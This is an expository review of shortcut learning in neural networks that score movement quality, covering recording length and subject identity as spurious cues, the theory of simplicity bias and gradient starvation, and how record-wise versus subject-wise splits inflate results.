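# Shortcut learning in movement scoring: how networks exploit recording length and other incidental cues, and how to detect it

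## What a shortcut is and how networks score movement

Shortcut learning occurs when a model reaches correct answers by a rule that works on data like its training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. It can happen in movement scoring, which means assigning a quality score to one performance of a known movement. Suppose physiotherapists score several hundred squats, and the people who squat badly also tend to squat slowly. Most of the low scores then belong to long recordings, so a neural network trained on those scores can do well by measuring how long each recording lasts, using little information about the knees, hips or heels. It would then give a low score to a slow, careful squat with excellent form, and might score a hurried, sloppy one near the top.

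In this example, duration is a nuisance variable, a property of a recording that should not affect the score but may correlate with it. Other nuisance variables include the person's identity and the laboratory that made the recording. Whether duration is a nuisance depends on the task, because some scoring schemes give marks for speed.

The best-known precedent is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps neared the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

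Medical imaging has a modern counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and held out a third system, in Indiana, for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai case above every NIH case reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set from those two systems. The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on that test set but only 0.815 in Indiana.

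Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. This shows that the images contained enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test this more directly, they assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates differed about tenfold, it did better on the internal test but not in Indiana. Other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the original gap, and the available data did not allow a full check.

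### Decision rules and the tests they pass

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, group such cases together as shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A decision rule is any mapping from input to output that a model implements. Their taxonomy starts with all possible rules and narrows them according to which tests each rule passes.

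Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that labels a picture "star" whenever it contains a white pixel fails even on these pictures, since moons have white pixels too. A rule based on overfitting features, which are accidents of individual training pictures, does well on those pictures but fails on new ones. A rule based on location, a shortcut feature, also works on new pictures from the same source, because they follow the same layout. Only a rule based on shape, the intended feature, still works when the objects move. The small, fully connected network they trained had learned to use location, and its performance fell to random guessing when they controlled for it. A convolutional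 network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

The same scheme applied to squats would look like this:

| Kind of feature | Fits the training data | Passes a test from the same source | Works when the correlation changes | Example in squat scoring |
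|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | No | No | No | The fact that the person starts upright |
| Overfitting | Yes | No | No | Sensor noise peculiar to single recordings |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No | Sequence length, the number of time steps in the recording |
| Intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depth, alignment and compensating movements |

An ordinary test exposes overfitting but cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both pass. Researchers usually shuffle one collection of recordings and set part of it aside for testing, so the training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) samples from the same distribution P. The accuracy of a rule f is the probability, under P, that f(x) equals the true score y, and the test set estimates this probability. Suppose that 85% of the slow squats in a collection have a low score and 85% of the fast ones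 have a high score. A rule that only applies a threshold to duration then has an expected accuracy of 85% on both the training and test sets. A rule that examines form and is right 85% of the time has the same expected accuracy. Collecting ten times as many test recordings would make the estimate more precise but would not help distinguish the two rules.

Testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, which Geirhos and colleagues call out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, can separate a shortcut from the intended rule. The test exposes a shortcut only if the cue it relies on no longer predicts the right answer. Moons in the toy pictures are smaller than stars, so counting white pixels also works. Randomising the size of the objects defeats that rule but not one based on location. Similarly, a scoring network that passes a test with new people or a new laboratory may still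 depend on duration if slow repetitions get low scores there too.

Geirhos and colleagues say the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and a network cannot infer it from the training data. Movement scoring has some advantage over object recognition here because there is usually a rubric, the written criteria human raters use to give the score. A rubric is rarely complete, but people can at least use it to argue about whether a cue belongs.

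### What goes in and what comes out

A scoring network typically takes in a table of numbers with one row per time step and one column per measured quantity. The columns may come from inertial measurement units (IMUs), body-worn sensors that record acceleration, angular velocity and often magnetic field along three axes each. Spilz and Munz (2022), in *Automatic Assessment of Functional Movement Screening Exercises with Deep Learning Architectures*, attached 17 IMUs to each participant and sampled them 120 times a second, which gives 153 motion values per time step. The columns can also hold the positions or angles of skeleton joints, either estimated by software from camera images or measured with a marker-based system. Other networks take the video itself as input, which is common in surgery.

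*A Comprehensive Review of Skeleton-based Movement Assessment Methods* (Hakim, 2020) distinguishes several forms of output. A network may choose from a fixed set of quality classes or predict a number on a continuous scale. Some systems instead measure how closely a performance resembles a reference performance, without using human scores. Shortcuts can arise in all of these, but the evidence on duration is easiest to interpret when a human rater has supplied the class or number, because we can then ask what the rater was supposed to judge.

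The main settings differ a good deal in this respect.

- The Functional Movement Screen (FMS) is a set of seven movements, among them the deep squat and the hurdle step, that experts score 3 (complete without compensation), 2 (complete with compensation), 1 (incomplete) or 0 (painful), as Xing, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Functional movement screen dataset collected with two Azure Kinect depth sensors*, describe.
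- KIMORE contains depth-camera recordings of healthy people and patients doing five rehabilitation exercises, with clinical scores from experts.
- UI-PRMD contains ten rehabilitation exercises by ten healthy people, who performed each one correctly and then incorrectly, imitating patients.
- JIGSAWS contains video and robot motion data from three surgical training tasks, with ratings that add up to between 6 and 30 points.

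The definitions of the four FMS levels don't include how long the movement takes. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) lists "time and motion" as one of the six items that make up the JIGSAWS total. A network that responds to duration might therefore be taking a shortcut on the FMS but following part of the rubric on JIGSAWS.

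The two rehabilitation datasets also raise the question of what their scores measure. Liao, Vakanski and Xian (2019), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Assessing Physical Rehabilitation Exercises*, had no graded human scores for UI-PRMD, so they computed their own. They compressed each recording from 117 joint measurements per time step to four, fitted a statistical model to the data, and converted the likelihood of each repetition under that model into a score between 0 and 1. A network trained on these scores learns to reproduce a formula. Healthy people also performed the incorrect repetitions, so any difference in pace from the correct ones would reflect how they act out an impairment. In KIMORE, clinicians assigned the scores, but every repetition by the same person has the same score, even if that person's third squat was better than the first.

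### Why recordings differ in length

Human activity recognition, which distinguishes activities such as walking, running and sitting, largely avoids unequal recording lengths by cutting recordings into windows of equal size. This works because even a quarter of a step cycle is still walking, as Spilz and Munz point out. A quality score cannot be divided this way. In their example, a person crouches perfectly, makes a slight mistake on the way up and finishes with a dangerous foot position. A window covering only the descent would be labelled with the score for the whole squat but contain neither error. The network therefore needs the entire repetition (one complete performance of the exercise), and people take very different amounts of time to complete one. At 120 samples a second, a two-second squat has a sequence length of 240 time steps and a five-second squat has 600.

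Most networks need inputs of a uniform size, so recordings can be padded or resampled. Padding fills short recordings with zeros up to a common length. The two-second squat would gain 360 empty rows, and the number of empty rows would reveal its duration. Masking is used with padding and makes the network skip the empty rows. Resampling interpolates every recording to the same number of time steps. If both squats are resampled to 300 rows, the row count no longer indicates duration, but each row covers 1/150 of a second in the short squat and 1/60 of a second in the long one.

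Older systems often treated timing as a separate alignment problem. Dynamic time warping, for example, stretches and compresses two sequences until corresponding moments line up, so that a program can compare a patient's squat with a reference squat step by step. Hakim found that about half of the systems under review instead used models built for sequences, such as recurrent networks, which process one time step after another and retain information from earlier steps. These methods were usually meant to make recordings comparable, and a method that does so may still let a model use duration.

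### Splits and measures

How researchers divide the data determines which shortcuts an evaluation can catch. In a record-wise split, the same person can appear in both the training and test data. A subject-wise split keeps everyone in the test data out of the training data. Most often, researchers do this by leaving out one person, training on everyone else, and repeating the process for each person. Performance commonly drops under a subject-wise split.

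Liao and colleagues took four repetitions from each of 51 people in the KIMORE dataset and divided the 204 repetitions at random, 142 for training and 62 for validation. About 97% of the validation repetitions can be expected to have at least one repetition by the same person, with the same score, in the training set. A network that recognised people by their build or habits could therefore return the right score without judging the movement. This doesn't prove that their network did so, but the validation result alone could not have ruled it out.

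A subject-wise split removes that route but leaves duration as a cue. If slow people generally score low, sequence length also predicts the scores of people who were not in the training set.

The abbreviation "LOSO" has two meanings in this literature. Spilz and Munz use it for leaving one subject out, which is a subject-wise split. In work on JIGSAWS, as Hendricks and colleagues explain, it means leaving one "super-trial" out, for example every operator's fourth attempt at a task. The same operators then appear in both training and test data, so the split is record-wise. The subject-wise split for JIGSAWS is called "LOUO", leave one user out.

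Results for classes often come as F1 scores. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With several classes, macro F1 averages the class values equally, while weighted F1 weights them by class size, and the two can differ widely. If 80 of 100 repetitions deserve a 2, ten a 1 and ten a 3, a model that always predicts 2 has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 score is 0.89 for the large class and zero for the others, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.71 and a macro F1 of 0.30. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which average it is, whether the model uses only recording length or all the available information.

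### The field in 2025

For a long time, most networks for rehabilitation scoring were tested on a few small datasets, and the splits and preprocessing varied from paper to paper.

In *Deep Learning for Skeleton Based Human Motion Rehabilitation Assessment*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2025) combined nine public sources, including KIMORE and UI-PRMD, into a common benchmark. They treated each exercise as a separate dataset, which gave 60 datasets, 39 with classes to predict and 21 with continuous scores. They evaluated nine network designs on all 60, using subject-wise splits. Where a dataset included both patients and healthy people, they tested only on the patients.

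The best design on the classification datasets, a compact convolutional network called LITEMV, reached a mean accuracy of 77.37%. A transformer, a network that relates every time step to every other, came within 0.15 percentage points, and the weakest design reached 66.79%. Most of these tasks have only two classes, correct and incorrect, so these accuracies leave much room for improvement. LITEMV's balanced accuracy, the average recall over the classes, was nearly seven points lower than its accuracy, which suggests that the networks have trouble with the rarer classes.

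Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues resampled every recording to the average length of its dataset, so none of the nine designs could score a repetition by counting its time steps. The averages range from 34 frames for one exercise to 847 for another. The largest are from KIMORE because each of its recordings holds several repetitions, so a recording's original length depends on both the number of repetitions and the person's pace. In the benchmark, the relative accuracy of LITEMV and the transformer showed no clear pattern across datasets with shorter and longer average recordings. This comparison does not show whether people who took longer on the same exercise also received lower scores.

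## The view that training favours the easiest cue

Duration can become a shortcut only if it correlates with the score. One possible reason a network would rely on it, even though the recording also shows the knees, hips and heels, is that training favours cues that reduce the error quickly. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Such cues therefore gain weight quickly, and once the error is small, little remains to drive further learning. If this is right, shortcuts can arise even when the intended cue is present in every recording and predicts the score perfectly.

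### Two perfect cues

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models trained this way, can be worked through by hand. Suppose every squat is either good (y = +1) or poor (y = −1), and two numbers describe it. The movement cue m summarises form and is +1 for good squats and −1 for poor ones. Good squats all last two seconds and poor ones five. The length cue l is how many half-seconds shorter a squat is than the 3.5-second midpoint, so it is +3 for good squats and −3 for poor ones. Either cue alone would give perfect accuracy.

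The model computes z = a·m + b·l, where a and b are the weights, and predicts "good" when z is positive. Its loss on one squat is log(1 + exp(−yz)). With σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the gradient is

∂loss/∂a = −σ(−yz) · y·m = −σ(−yz)

∂loss/∂b = −σ(−yz) · y·l = −3σ(−yz)

because y·m is 1 and y·l is 3 for every squat. The factor σ(−yz) is the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so the length weight grows three times as fast. If both weights start at zero, b equals 3a after every step. The output for a good squat is then a·1 + 3a·3 = 10a. Length supplies 9a of this, nine times as much as movement.

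If the lengths are reversed at test, so that good squats are slow and poor ones fast, the output for a good squat becomes a − 9a = −8a, and the model classifies it as poor. By symmetry, it classifies every poor squat as good. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, even though the movement cue still matches the correct label for every squat.

Longer training would not help. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that logistic regression on perfectly separable data converges to the max-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. In this example, that direction again weights length three times as heavily as movement.

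The model also learns the movement cue more slowly when the length cue is present. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Every training squat then has yz = 5, and the probability assigned to the wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.007, which leaves almost no gradient for either weight. With movement as the only cue, that probability would still be 0.38 after the first step. If the steps are very small and the total training time (number of steps multiplied by learning rate) is 100, the movement weight reaches 0.69 with the length cue and 4.57 without it.

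### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can combine cues in ways a linear model cannot, so they might avoid this problem. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. They counted a feature as simpler if its best decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces. The simple feature needed one cut to separate the classes, while each complex feature needed four because the classes alternated in five bands.

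To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features across the test examples, which broke the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (their AUC) to 0.5, which is chance when the classes are equal in size. Shuffling all the complex features together left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a fully connected network did so even with 249 complex features. The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the complex features once the simple feature was removed, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

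An image version gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change their outputs. One of the four designs, trained on the photographs alone, reached 95.4%.

Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy alongside complex features that could each give 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. This preference for simple rules, called simplicity bias, is often used to explain why networks generalise well, but here it lowered accuracy even though the training and test data came from the same distribution.

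These experiments show that a network can rely exclusively on one cue, but they do not show how common this is in movement data, because faults in a squat do not come in alternating bands. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later treated the idea more rigorously for small networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends it to transformers, where the loss can drop once the model has learned one easy pattern, even if it has not learned the harder ones.

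### Gradient starvation

When learning one cue slows the learning of another, the effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory and proved that, in a linearised network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

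The demonstration used two interlocking crescents of points and a network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved apart just enough to leave a margin of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

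Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The network was right 94.61% of the time on average but only 40.35% for blond men, its worst group, although hair colour is visible in the photographs.

Their best-known result is weaker evidence for this view. A network trained on coloured digits scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% after the colours were reversed. But a quarter of the training labels were deliberately made wrong, so digit shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% or 90% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so any method that minimises training error would have used it.

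### When some recordings break the pattern

Real data would contain some slow, good squats, so length would not always agree with the score. Suppose it agrees for a proportion α of the squats in the worked example. The first gradient step then gives movement and length weights in the ratio 1 to 3(2α − 1), so length gets the larger weight whenever α is above two-thirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the intended cue's strength. A linear model trained on synthetic data behaved as the condition predicts.

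With only two cues, the model would keep getting the exceptions, the slow, good squats, wrong, and the resulting gradients would eventually push the length weight back down. The max-margin solution now uses movement alone, although Soudry and colleagues showed that convergence to it is very slow. A model with many inputs can also reduce its error by memorising the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed this in a setting close to the squat example. Their linear model had 300 inputs: a perfect cue of ±1, a shortcut of ±10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, using the shortcut for most of them and the noise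 to fit the rest, but it scored under 40% on the test. They proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue when the shortcut is strong enough, few training examples contradict it, and there are enough noise inputs. They found similar behaviour in neural networks.

Movement datasets seem to give networks many opportunities for this kind of memorising. A two-second squat in Spilz and Munz's format contains 36,720 numbers, and many datasets have only a few hundred repetitions.

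### How predictive and how available a cue is

The "strength" of a feature in this early theory mixes two properties that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is the probability that a cue alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They raised availability by amplification, which makes a cue larger or repeats it, and lowered it by nesting, which puts the cue through layers of nonlinear transformation.

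In their main experiments, the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right as often or less often. They measured shortcut bias, a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to +1. Eight-layer networks relied too much on the more available cue when the two were equally predictive. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on the intended cue even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the intended cue.

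Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate theory for a wide two-layer ReLU network. It predicts that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of availability and class separation. Class separation is the distance, in standard deviations, from a class's average to the decision boundary. If a movement cue is right 90% of the time (a separation of 1.28) and a length cue is right 85% of the time (1.04), the length cue needs to be only about 1.24 times as available to have the greater influence. The theory uses several approximations, so this ratio is a rough guide at best.

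Linear models had almost no such bias in these experiments, unlike in the squat example, because Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes. When no set of weights classifies every example correctly, a single decision rule minimises the loss, and a linear model can compensate for a larger cue by giving it a smaller weight. With two perfect cues, many rules drive the loss towards zero, and the scale of the cues determines which one gradient descent approaches.

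The bias also appeared in pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, where networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds in unusual settings. Outside synthetic data, however, availability and predictivity are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with a shortcut's correlation with the label.

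### Why length is an easy cue

Length is a single number that a network can obtain without locating a joint or a moment in the movement. Sensor noise doesn't affect it, though it may still predict the score poorly. Any layer that counts or averages time steps can expose it. Suppose we pad squat recordings with zeros to 600 time steps, and one internal channel outputs 1 on every real time step and 0 on the padding. Averaging that channel over time gives 0.4 for a two-second squat (240 time steps) and 1.0 for a five-second one (600 time steps). A recurrent network can also track length by adding a constant at each time step.

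In Hermann and colleagues' terms, length is a highly amplified cue with little nesting, because every row repeats it. Knee alignment is harder to judge, since the network must combine several sensors at the right moment and allow for differences in build. Length would lose some of its advantage if raters penalised both rushed and very slow squats, because the network would then need two thresholds for length instead of one.

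This argument is an inference from how networks process sequences. Experiments that deliberately introduce a length difference can test it directly. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) describes shortcut learning in time-series models as largely underexplored.

### Rescaling the inputs and changing the optimiser

The factor of three in the worked example comes from the units. If we had measured length in minutes, the cue would have been ±0.025 and would hardly have mattered. Standardising the inputs removes this arbitrariness by giving each the same spread. Both cues become ±1, and their weights grow equally. When length reverses, the two contributions cancel and the output is exactly zero, which favours neither class. This is better than being wrong every time, but the movement cue still doesn't determine the answer.

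Standardising is also less useful for networks that read whole recordings. Recording length is usually the number of rows in the table, not a column, so rescaling the sensor columns leaves it unchanged. Standardising also doesn't address nesting, which is how much processing a network needs to extract a cue. When Hermann and colleagues gave two cues the same amplitude but nested only the intended one, networks still favoured the other, which was easier to extract.

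A network's preference for dominant cues depends partly on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser with which networks learn different features at a more even rate. On digit images with a misleading pixel, gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright. The preference for dominant cues therefore helps when the dominant cue is the intended one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise finds that the best amount of simplicity bias varies by task.

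### Larger and more varied data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when more data should help. They treat learning as compression: the best rule is the one that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on N examples. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, and a more accurate rule has a lower cost per example. A learner should therefore switch from length to form when

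N > (extra bits to describe the form rule) / (bits saved per repetition)

If the form rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per repetition, the switch comes at 4,000 repetitions. If the rule saves only a twentieth of a bit, the switch comes at 40,000. If length predicts the scores just as well as form does, the switch never comes. More varied data help by making length a worse predictor, which increases the saving.

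Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added colours and watermarks. Across many settings, the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts abrupt switches.

More data can also make shortcut learning worse. The watermarks were hard to learn but highly predictive, and with enough examples the networks switched from using digit shape to using the watermarks. Similarly, a large collection of squats from many laboratories might lead a network to learn cues that identify each laboratory.

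### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before fine-tuning it on the task. Marty and colleagues suggest that it could make complex rules easier to learn, because the network already contains some of the structure they need. However, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helped with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data but did not correct biases within those data.

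Their theorem for logistic regression shows why. When the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

final weights = (a part fixed by the training data) + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training data)

Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it affects the final weights only in directions in which the training data do not vary. If the data include some slow, good squats and some fast, poor ones, length and form vary separately, and the data determine the weights on both regardless of the pretrained starting point.

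Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in large image models. They tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint correlated with the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained models were hardly more robust to this change than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy under ordinary conditions. They were much more robust, however, to upside-down images and to tints that were absent from training. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining reduced but did not eliminate the influence of the background in their bird images.

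Recent work on foundation models, large pretrained models meant for many tasks, suggests that scale has not removed the problem. The closest data to movement recordings come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity as many parallel time series. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports an audit of three such models. In all 12 combinations tested, the share of variation in the models' internal features that reflected a person's identity was 13 to 89 times that of a random baseline, and fine-tuning raised this share by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share related to diagnosis rose by at most 8.4 points, and only where earlier research had established an EEG marker. *DEFT* (2026) finds that identity is easier to read out from pretrained features than from raw EEG features, while class labels are only slightly easier. As with the hospital signatures in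 chest X-rays, these results do not prove that a classifier uses the identity information.

Studies of pathology models, which analyse images of tissue, come closer to showing an effect on predictions. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) finds that images cluster by medical centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an evaluation of 20 models that found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. This supports the case for scale, but no model was fully robust. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), models whose internal features reflected biology more strongly also lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

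Length is a known shortcut in language reward models, which score the answers of other language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant length biases in every reward model tested. An older model favoured long answers, while newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, could instead prefer short, wrong answers to correct ones. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found that fine-tuning can introduce shortcuts even into models that have already learned to follow instructions.

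Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. They gave the models the start of a straight line or a single wave and compared the probabilities of two continuations, one that kept the pattern and one that added more waves. The largest model favoured the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues regard this mostly as a strength. The test shows a preference for simplicity but not a shortcut, because nothing in the input pointed to the added waves. They also found that a related model, which groups its input into blocks of 16 time steps, reproduced slow waves well but largely missed fast ones. A scoring network with the same tendency would pick up a person's overall pace more easily than a brief wobble of the knee.

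## The view that datasets and test splits supply the shortcut

A network's tendency to learn easy cues is harmless if those cues are valid, so another view is that shortcuts come from how people collect and divide the data. When all of a person's repetitions have the same score, as in KIMORE, a network tested with a record-wise split can do well by recognising people. This is a good use of the training data, and even a statistically ideal learner with no bias towards simple rules would do the same. Changing the split, rather than the optimiser, would remove the advantage of recognising people.

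### One score per person

The dataset that Spilz and Munz recorded has much the same problem, because many people received the same score for every repetition of an exercise, even though the programme was meant to tire them so that their form would vary. The dataset covers 20 people (their paper also gives the number as 17) and four FMS exercises: the deep squat, the hurdle step, the inline lunge and the trunk stability push-up. Each person was meant to do 45 squats, 45 push-ups, 90 hurdle steps and 90 lunges, and 3,374 repetitions were usable. Three physiotherapists scored each repetition independently from video, and the majority score was used. All three agreed on 74% of the repetitions.

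Spilz and Munz first tested their network with five random, record-wise splits. They then left out one person at a time, for ten people.

| Exercise | Random split, test repetitions (macro F1) | Leave-one-out runs, validation repetitions by known people (weighted F1) | Leave-one-out runs, unseen person (weighted F1 ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep squat | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.485 ± 0.427 |
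| Push-up | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.154 ± 0.318 |
| Inline lunge | 0.825 | 0.880 | 0.331 ± 0.177 |
| Hurdle step | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.301 ± 0.284 |

The first and last columns use different averages, so subtracting one from the other does not give the size of the drop. Spilz and Munz changed the measure because of the single scores. If every squat by the test person deserves a 2, there are no 1s or 3s to classify. Counting those classes as zero would give a perfect network a macro F1 of 0.33, although its weighted F1 would be 1. The middle column allows a fairer comparison because it gives the weighted F1 for held-out repetitions from people in the training set. From the middle column to the last, weighted F1 falls from 0.953 to 0.485 for squats and from 0.954 to 0.154 for push-ups.

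The squat results have a standard deviation of 0.427, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.485, so the network must have been almost entirely right about some people and almost entirely wrong about others. This would happen if it gave each new person the score of the training participant they most resembled. It would also happen if the network did score form but made consistent errors on certain people.

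The drop alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Two people who both deserve a 2 may compensate differently, one by lifting the heels and the other by leaning forward, and a training set of fewer than 20 people may include only one of these compensations. Another problem with the push-up is that only a few participants could do it correctly.

In *Correction*, Spilz and Munz (2025) restored a third decimal place to these figures and explained that they had chosen the network's settings by validation performance, not test performance. Their conclusions did not change. However, the validation repetitions came from the same people as the training repetitions, so the search over 90 combinations of settings could have favoured networks that recognised people well.

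### How far identity alone can go

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple test of how well a model can do by recognising people. The diagnoses are shuffled at random between people, with all of a person's recordings given the same label, and the model is then trained and tested with a record-wise split. After the shuffle, nothing in the recordings predicts the diagnosis across people, but a model that recognises a person can still return that person's label from training. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of results that identity alone can produce.

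They applied the test to smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, the models trained on shuffled labels had AUCs centred on 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The model trained on the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that range, so its high score was no evidence that it had learned anything about the disease. In a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the model trained on the true labels did better than nearly all the shuffled ones, so it had apparently learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

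In *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to EEG and to electrocardiograms (ECG), which record the heart's electrical activity. In the four datasets below, each person has one fixed diagnosis. The figures are macro F1 scores, in per cent, for a transformer called Medformer.

| Dataset | People | Classes | Same people in training and test | New people in test | Same people, shuffled diagnoses | Naming the person |
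|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFTD (EEG) | 88 | 3 | 97.56 | 48.72 | 97.12 | 98.72 |
| TDBrain (EEG) | 72 | 2 | 96.51 | 83.69 | 85.95 | 86.56 |
| PTB (ECG) | 198 | 2 | 99.90 | 69.93 | 99.69 | 99.66 |
| PTB-XL (ECG) | 17,596 | 5 | 88.02 | 59.97 | 71.15 | 76.64 |

On ADFTD and PTB, shuffling the diagnoses lowered the network's score by less than half a percentage point. This shows that the network did not need to learn about disease, because recognising the person was enough for a near-perfect score. It does not establish Wang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the network had learned almost nothing about disease from the true labels. The drop was larger on TDBrain and PTB-XL, where people were harder to recognise, so the network must have used some information about disease on those datasets.

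Having many people in PTB-XL did not solve the problem, because each person contributed about 11 one-second samples. After a random split, most test samples still came from people who also had samples in the training data.

Results from Wang and colleagues' simplest network, a multilayer perceptron, are further evidence that recognizing people inflated the scores. On PTB-XL, the network was very poor at naming people (4.68%), and it scored almost the same on known people (52.98%) as on new ones (51.13%). On PTB, it named people almost perfectly (99.21%), and its score fell from 99.63% on known people to 70.02% on new ones. Both datasets contained the cue, but the score was inflated only where the network could extract that cue. This fits the idea of availability from research on training, so the two views partly complement each other.

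The same thing happens with movement. For *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 grasps by 40 children, half of them with autism. Each child reached for a bottle to place it, pour from it or pass it to someone. The groups were similar in age, height, gender and IQ. The classifier distinguished them with an accuracy of 1.00 under a record-wise split and 0.75 under a subject-wise split. A classifier trained to identify the individual child was also right every time, and record-wise accuracy was not significantly better with the true group labels than with shuffled labels.

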